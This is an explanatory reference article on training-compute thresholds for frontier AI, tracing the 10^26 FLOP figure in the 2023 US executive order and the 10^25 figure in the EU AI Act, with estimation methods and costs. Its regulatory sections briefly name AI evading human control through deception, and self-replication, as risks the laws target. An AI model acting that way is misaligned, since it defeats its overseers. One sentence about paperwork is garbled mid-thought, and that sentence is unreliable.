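# Training-Compute Thresholds as a Definition of Frontier AI: Where 10^25 and 10^26 Came From and How Well They Last

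## What training compute is and how a law can use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 governments have used it to identify the models that worry them most. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger to society at large. Both figures are compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law treats a model differently. They are a proxy for how much harm a model could do, which regulators cannot yet measure well.

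An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts those numbers. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Every prediction and adjustment requires arithmetic, and a large model is trained on trillions of tokens.

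### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

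Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that pace, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach 10^26, so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

A law can set a threshold in FLOP/s, which applies to a computing cluster whatever its owner does with it, or in FLOP, which applies to a trained model however long the training took. Biden's order contained one of each. People often write "FLOPs" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

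### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers normally estimate training compute, either from the hardware or from the model. Both methods appear in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that peak they actually achieve (the utilisation), and by the running time in seconds. Take 25,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

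25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the weak point in this calculation, because outsiders have to guess it, though a developer can measure its own. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilisation for large language models when nothing better is known. It also cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that reached between 43% and 52%. At 52%, the same chips running for the same 90 days would perform 1.01 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

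The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware. For each token, the forward pass (the prediction) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, hence the formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

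Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25. Both worked examples are therefore above the European threshold and below the American one.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by all of them overstates the total. The European Commission lets providers choose any method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is within 30% of the true figure. With that margin, Llama's range of 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 is entirely above the 10^25 threshold, but a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 could be on either side of it.

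### What goes into the count

Training has several stages. A developer first pretrains a model on a huge body of text, then improves it by fine-tuning (further training on smaller, chosen data) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor behavior that scores well. The scores may come from a separate reward model. Some of the training text may be synthetic (written by another model). In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger parent model.

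Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes computation "used across the activities and methods" that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and the Commission's annex gives providers a way to apply this.

| Where the compute goes | In the Commission's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples later thrown away |
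| Training earlier weights that the new model incorporates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count |
| Training reward models | Need not count |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments with discarded results | Need not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not count |

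Heim and Koessler had recommended a much narrower measure that counted only pretraining compute. They argued that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and took at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They also said that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, and that re-measuring a model after each round of fine-tuning would create too much paperwork for developers.

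The argument about size has aged badly. In Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining is 90–99% of the total at the time of the Act's drafting, but compute for reasoning training (post-training, largely by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through problems at length) was growing about tenfold every three to five months. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning already came to a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. A count that stops at pretraining would now miss a good deal. The paperwork argument still seems right to me-

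too developers, or ought to: a firm that re-tunes someone else's model every few weeks would have to redo the sum each time.

The same model can also have different compute totals in different jurisdictions. Europe counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Biden's order, on Epoch AI's reading, counted only pretraining and post-training. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

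### What the two lines cost

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, working in 8-bit precision (a coarse number format that doubles the chip's speed) at 40% efficiency. Each chip then delivers 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so reaching 10^25 takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. Reaching 10^26 costs ten times as much, $69 million. Clark then multiplied these costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed attempts, which gave $10.4 million and $104 million.

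The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that trains in 16-bit pays about twice as much to reach the threshold as one that trains in 8-bit on the same chips.

Those are 2024 prices. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has held, Clark's first pair of figures falls to about $3 million and $30 million by October 2026. A recent training run provides a rough check. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report that the media and information company Thomson Reuters spent under $450,000 on chips for the three-week final run of its largest model, with no more than 368 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips available. If all of them ran throughout, that is about $2.40 per chip-hour, for a chip a little over twice as fast as the H100. With Clark's other assumptions unchanged, 10^25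 costs about $3.7 million and 10^26 about $37 million. Together, the two estimates suggest roughly $3–4 million and $30–40 million today, for chip time alone.

Chip time for one training run is a small part of what a model costs. Chen and colleagues estimate that development cost about $40 million in total, including staff and experiments. They also started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. On the assumptions above, their final run used perhaps 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. But the Commission's rule on earlier weights would also count the compute that went into Qwen.

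A fixed number of operations costs less every year, and developers keep buying more operations, so a fixed threshold quickly falls behind frontier training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, with chips getting 1.41 times faster, clusters 1.69 times larger and runs 1.53 times longer.

### Why a regulator would count operations

The case for counting training compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured curves relating a model's training compute to its loss. Loss is the size of the model's errors when it predicts data. It falls smoothly as developers add compute, with parameters and data to match. A bigger model can hold more patterns, and more text contains more patterns to find.

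Practical ability improves less smoothly with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Either way, compute is only indirectly related to risk, because it affects loss, which affects capability, which in turn affects risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms make it cruder still, since they reach a given capability with less compute.

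The main reason to use training compute is that the alternatives are harder to measure. Compute is a single number that developers must estimate anyway to book their chips, so they know it roughly before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining.

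The third attraction, that outsiders can check compute, is still mostly a possibility. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's data or code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

### A filter or a verdict

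A law can use a compute threshold as a filter to select models for notification, testing or closer inspection. It can also treat crossing the threshold as enough to establish that a model is too dangerous to build or release.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs licensing or monitoring. The same number can be either kind of threshold. In a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^25 FLOP is a strict limit, while in two others it is only the point where licensing or monitoring begins, and prohibition starts at 10^27.

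Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor way to decide which ones are dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp lines. Nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous between 9.9 × 10^25 and 10.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That arbitrariness is tolerable if crossing the threshold triggers a report and some tests, but much harder to defend if it triggers a ban.

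Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how a judgment about a model's safety would need a standard for acceptable danger. American aviation rules, for example, hold that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A total of training operations comes with no comparable estimate of harm, so the three would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and rely on tests of what a model can do for later decisions.

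The rest of this reference uses its own four tests, which come from no statute, to judge how well each law and definition lasts, as distinct from whether it was a good idea. Copying is whether later texts take over the wording unchanged, legal force is whether the text stays law, coverage is whether it still catches the leading models, and fit is whether it still tracks the danger it stood for. A definition can do well on one test and badly on another. Lawmakers may go on copying a figure after the law that introduced it is no longer in force, and a threshold that still catches every leading model may also catch dozens of harmless ones.

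## The US executive order of 2023 and the figure 10^26

The figure of 10^26 was in print before any government used it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how governments might oversee the most capable AI models, was published in July 2023, nearly four months before President Biden signed his executive order. Its appendix, in the version revised that November, gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold a regulator could set.

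### An example in an appendix

The paper has 24 authors. Four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, so people from companies that a threshold would regulate contributed to it. Most of the others came from universities and policy institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where the lead author worked, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). According to a note in the paper, a listed author need not endorse every claim. One author, Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published an attack on compute thresholds a year later.

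Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models in words, as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks.) Their examples of danger are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading disinformation tailored to each reader, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control. They admit that this definition is too imprecise for regulation.

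"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, looked for a rule that would let developers know before training whether it applied to them, but said nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance which models would turn out dangerous. It therefore listed options without recommending any. The simplest was to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper gave the usual reasons, that compute correlates with ability and is known in advance, and added that a company that can pay for so much compute can probably pay for compliance. It put the cost of compute alone at close to $100 million or more, which fits the $104 million that Clark calculated the following March.

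They also warned that as algorithms improve, models under the threshold become steadily more likely to be dangerous. They proposed a formula that would lower the threshold as newer models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. A threshold of 10^26 set in October 2023 and lowered at that rate would have halved four times by October 2026, to about 6 × 10^24. That is below the European figure and would cover many more developers than the few that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

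They also worried about open release, because a developer could publish a model trained just under the threshold and someone else could train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for openly released models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

The appendix also suggests using the number for an exemption. Because any definition would include harmless models, a regulator could begin by exempting every model trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", which would spare small and academic developers. This use of the figure is more modest, since it commits a regulator only to the view that smaller models are safe enough to leave alone, without settling anything about larger ones.

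Some of the authors preferred a moving threshold, with regulation covering any model trained with more compute than the models already in use.

### Drawing the line by naming models

The White House drew a roughly similar line in the same month, without mentioning compute. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies promised, among other things, to test major new models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect unreleased model weights.

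The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits promises that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Five released models marked that frontier: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. As CNAS (2023) pointed out, this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also narrow systems that lack its breadth.

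Anyone who has used GPT-4 has some idea of where a line like this falls, and a developer cannot get under it by training more efficiently. But the text contains no test for "overall more powerful", so each company had to judge its own models. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promises now cover many ordinary models, because so many have overtaken GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, they cover only models that surpass every existing one, and a model that matches a rival's best is exempt.

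In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that companies renting out computing power should have to check who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks do. The duty would begin at a set number of operations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. They suggested setting this threshold at the amount used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (OpenAI has published no figure), so the suggested threshold was around a fifth of 10^26.

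Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, and to be ready to lower it as algorithms improved or raise it if society got better at coping with powerful models. They also warned that a developer could split a training run between cloud companies, just as some bank customers split their money into smaller deposits when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. They proposed that providers watch for this, share information with each other and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They recommended that the Commerce Department run the scheme under an executive order.

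### Two definitions in one order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains a definition in words and, in a different place, a set of numbers that serve a different purpose.

Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work across a wide range of contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, from raw data without human labels. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling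 powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities meets the definition even if safeguards stop users from exploiting them.

The order's definition includes three of the four dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation* and omits disinformation. The clause on human control is nearly identical in the two texts, including the phrase "through means of deception". This suggests that Biden's drafters knew the paper, but the paper was revised in November 2023, after the order, so the similarity doesn't prove which text borrowed from the other.

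Section 3(k) works poorly as a trigger for legal duties, for the reason Anderljung and colleagues had found in their own wording. A company can apply most of the definition only after difficult tests on a finished model. But Biden wanted reports from companies that were still planning a model, or merely "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, so section 4.2(b) set numerical thresholds.

| What the order's interim test covered | The figure | Who had to report |
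|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The developer |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed it |
| A model trained by a foreign customer of an American cloud company | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster like the one above | The cloud company, under regulations that Commerce was to propose |

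The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, which closed a loophole, since chips can do much of the computation for training in either format.

The cluster rule covered the sites where a company could train a reportable model in weeks. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At the 30% utilisation Epoch AI suggests assuming, it would take about 39 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, the format Clark assumed, 10^20 operations per second is the peak speed of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

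The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, and neither the order nor *Frontier AI Regulation* explains why. That paper left narrow models out of its definition, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better. At Clark's 2024 prices, before his allowance for failed attempts, 10^23 operations cost about $69,000, so the argument that a compute threshold spares universities and small firms does not hold for the biological figure.

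The definition in section 3(k) and the interim compute thresholds did not cover the same set of models, and while the interim test applied, the thresholds decided who had to report. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences was reportable above 10^23 operations, even though it lacked the "broad data" that section 3(k) requires and might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. A general model that met every part of section 3(k) but took 5 × 10^25 operations to train was not reportable.

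The duties were modest, and nothing in section 4.2 stopped a company from training or releasing a model of any size. A developer had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering, who owned the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until official testing guidance existed, the red-team results covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Most of these topics were already in the July commitments, but companies now had to give the results to the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

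### A stopgap

Biden's order set its compute thresholds as interim figures. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The thresholds applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". The 10^26 threshold in the cloud provision was temporary on the same terms.

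So the order's permanent definition was the one in words, and 10^26 was a temporary substitute. California, New York and Illinois later wrote that temporary figure into their own laws.

The Commerce Department used the order while it was in force. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The companies' answers are confidential.

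### Why 10^26

The order does not explain the figure. The closest thing to a documented reason is the appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, but its arguments (correlation with capability, predictability, ability to pay) support having a compute threshold much better than they support setting it at 10^26. They would justify 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 equally well.

The usual inference is that the drafters wanted a threshold above every existing model. At about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, 10^26 met that aim, which also fit the policy discussion of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no general model to date had sufficiently dangerous abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation could. The July commitments also started just above GPT-4. On this reading, the order's number and the July list of named models both separate existing models from the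 next generation. The drafters probably chose 10^26 because they wanted a round number, since 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and 10^26 is the next power of ten.

ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in September 2024, fits this account. It reports that the people who wrote such rules described the thresholds as an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from the next generation. No publicly available model had reached 10^26 by then, although some companies had probably begun building one that would.

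It is not publicly known who in the administration chose the figure, whether they took it from the paper, whether any company told them how much compute GPT-4 had actually used, or how they arrived at 10^23 for biology.

If the threshold was meant to stay one generation ahead, the margin was small. Epoch AI measured growth in training compute of about 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate developers cover a factor of five in roughly thirteen months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they should have reached 10^26 around April 2024. They took somewhat longer, but a fixed number could not have marked the next generation for more than a year or two, which is a good reason to have made it temporary.

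### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics objected to the figure for several reasons. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of size 10^26. This is a weak objection to Biden's order, because the developer would have had to send some reports to the Commerce Department and could then have continued building the model.

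Hooker made a better objection in a July 2024 paper, arguing that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such totals as a proxy for risk and that the thresholds then in place were likely to fail. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the measure had been created in good faith but was already becoming outdated because developers were doing more with smaller models. He added that a widely used product can do more harm than a larger experimental one. Omaar (2024) argued against computing thresholds to the Commerce Department in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

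Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI safety laws, acknowledged that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. He defended them as the best measure available and thought that some of the opposition came from people who wanted no regulation at all.

The exact threshold was arbitrary, and Anderljung and colleagues had presented it only as an example, but that matters little when crossing it triggers only a report. Hooker and Jernite raised a more serious objection, that compute may be a poor measure of danger wherever the threshold is set. Regular updates would not fully answer this objection, since Commerce could change the number every year and still be measuring the wrong thing.

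There was also confusion in the public argument between total operations and operations per second. The ABC News article gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed at which the order required companies to report a computing cluster.

### From reports to export licences

In September 2024 BIS proposed turning the one-off survey into a regular reporting requirement. Its draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), repeats the order's verbal definition and applies the requirement to models and clusters that meet Commerce's technical conditions. The threshold for models was again 10^26. Companies would report every quarter on their past activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that dropped out of scope would have to keep filing until it had sent seven consecutive quarterly reports with nothing new. Companies would also have to answer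 BIS's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The figure stayed at 10^26 while its justification changed, which is easier to do with a number than with a description. Anderljung and colleagues had offered it as a sign that a model might endanger the public. The Defense Production Act concerns American industry's ability to supply the country's defence, so BIS argued mainly on that basis. It reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would need dual-use models, so the government had to know how many companies were building them, how reliable the models were and how well their developers protected them. BIS mentioned dangerous abilities last, as something that hostile states or terrorists might exploit.

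BIS expected to update its technical conditions as technology advanced, but it never had the chance. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal that had not been finalised.

The figure's next use had much heavier consequences. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that it also added a control on the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Closed-weight models are those whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone who has a model's weights can run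 it, so BIS treated exporting them much like exporting advanced chips.

The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. Under the diffusion rule, a developer could need a government licence before sending such a model's weights to a foreign recipient, and might not get one. The complaint that the threshold is arbitrary matters more under the diffusion rule, because a badly placed threshold can lose a developer a customer or block a data centre.

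The rule exempted open-weight models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the rule, says that it would not inhibit the publication of weights "in any way". A company could therefore publicly release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, making it available even to the governments the rule was meant to keep out, while a private transfer of the same weights might need a licence. Whether the rule applied no longer depended on compute alone, but also on whether the weights were published.

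BIS again tried to avoid fixing the number permanently. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the threshold as adjustable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, pressed BIS on how it would adjust the threshold. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* lists algorithmic progress and the compute used outside pretraining among the factors to consider in future updates.

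### Revocation

On 17 January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) published another Biden order, on building AI infrastructure, that cited Executive Order 14110 as a statement of national priorities. Three days later Donald Trump took office and revoked 14110, which had been in force for just under fifteen months. Commerce had not replaced the interim figures, so the 10^26 threshold for models still applied until then.

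On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which his administration has since treated as the starting point of its AI policy. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from that December, opens by citing it. By June 2026 Trump had returned to the idea of a special class of frontier models, but he left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify.

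The revocation removed the instruction for Commerce to ask companies about their models but, strictly speaking, not the department's power to do so. BIS had drawn that power from the Defense Production Act, through an older executive order that delegated it to Commerce.

The diffusion rule lasted a few months longer than the order because BIS had issued it as a change to its export regulations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note of 30 January, argued that the policy aims behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and advised companies to start preparing. The rule's licensing and compliance requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim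 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and, later, a replacement.

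## The EU AI Act and the figure 10^25

On 28 November 2023, four weeks after Biden signed his executive order, a draft of the AI Act set the threshold at 10^26, the same figure as in the American order. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in the early hours of 9 December. There seems to be no public record of why they lowered it, though the drafts and press briefings from those weeks narrow down the possible reasons.

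### From uses to models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI according to how people used it. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A company that supplied a model for others to build on had few obligations beyond cooperating with them.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each worked out a position before negotiating with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency, which writes its drafts, passes to a different country every six months. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final deal, describes how the governments' position changed. Slovenia's presidency excluded general-purpose AI, and France's restored it. Under the Czech presidency, the Council adopted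 its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to later Commission rules. A provider could have avoided those requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

Parliament moved more slowly and adopted its position on 14 June 2023, when ChatGPT had been spreading for half a year. It wanted providers of every foundation model to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them with help from independent experts, and document any they could not remove. Parliament defined these models by their broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks, with no numerical threshold.

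Neither position used training compute to sort models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, that idea came late, from GovAI, the institute where the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* worked. The analysis also quotes that paper's example of 10^26. If it is right about where the idea came from, the European and American thresholds share a source.

Negotiations stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models in the Act, while Parliament wanted to regulate all of them. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) describes the outcome as a compromise, built on a Commission proposal, that put light duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on models that could pose systemic risk. Compute gave the negotiators a way to tell which models belonged in the upper tier.

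### Ten days in 2023

Spain held the Council presidency that autumn. Spain's compromise text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), placed a model in the upper tier if it met either of two thresholds. A model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations (printed as "10~26"), and to have a significant effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The presidency wanted the governments' approval on 6 December, in time for the last round of talks.

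| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough for the upper tier | One factor the Commission weighs when it designates a model |
| Who must evaluate the model | Providers of all general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
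| "High-impact capabilities" | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models' | The same |

The compute threshold changed in the last ten days of negotiations, while the verbal definition stayed the same. The negotiators lowered the threshold for the upper tier by a factor of ten and moved the duty to evaluate models out of the lower tier. That looks like a bargain in which Parliament accepted lighter duties for most models in return for an upper tier that covered more of them. The documents are consistent with such a trade but don't prove that it happened.

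*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the trilogue considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. By the usual formula (six operations per parameter per token), 10^21 is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model, tiny even in 2023, on about 170 billion tokens. So the options ranged from regulating nearly every language model to regulating none then on the market.

The change from implementing to delegated acts gave governments less control over the threshold. Spain's presidency had wanted implementing acts because member states are more involved in them. The Commission writes a delegated act, and Parliament or the Council can block it but cannot amend it. Governments that later wanted a different threshold therefore had to persuade the Commission to act.

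### What officials said it was for

The Commission explained the figure to journalists on the Monday after the deal. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, officials said they had chosen 10^25 to capture the current generation of frontier models. They called it an initial threshold, which the Commission could update and would eventually combine with other benchmarks. They also said lawmakers had not discussed whether it applied to any particular model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, which covered the same press conference, called it "completely unclear" who the strictest rules were for.

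These two statements are hard to reconcile, because anyone who picks a number to catch the leading models must have some idea how big those models are. The Commission's technical staff may have had estimates that the politicians never discussed. Verdict reported at the time that outside experts thought only GPT-4 met the threshold, though they too were relying on estimates.

After the negotiations, the European Commission stated on a question-and-answer page that the threshold is there "to capture the most advanced models", which a handful of companies develop and which cost tens of millions of euros to train. The page does not explain how the negotiators arrived at the number. Erben and colleagues were less certain about the purpose, writing only that the figure "was likely established" to catch the top models of the time.

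It is only an inference that negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because the higher figure would have missed GPT-4. The timing fits, and GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 falls between the two figures, but the Commission's account of what lawmakers discussed counts against this explanation.

### How the presumption works

Article 3 of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that others build on the model. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced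 general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, whereas Biden's order described the dangerous abilities themselves. Under the Act, a model can therefore stop having high-impact capabilities without changing, because newer models have overtaken it.

The word "specific" is also a problem. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 lists dangers such as invented facts, bias and disinformation, and asks whether the Act ignores them when they come from smaller models. Read literally, the Act does ignore them, even if a small model with a hundred million users does more damage than a large one with few.

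Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. There is no agreed test for such capabilities, so under the Act the Commission presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act counts only floating-point operations, which appears to leave out the integer operations that the American order included.

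A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, providers know this early. Erben and colleagues estimate that about one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, a developer is sure its model will meet the threshold, so a prompt notification gives the regulator advance warning but little evidence about risk.

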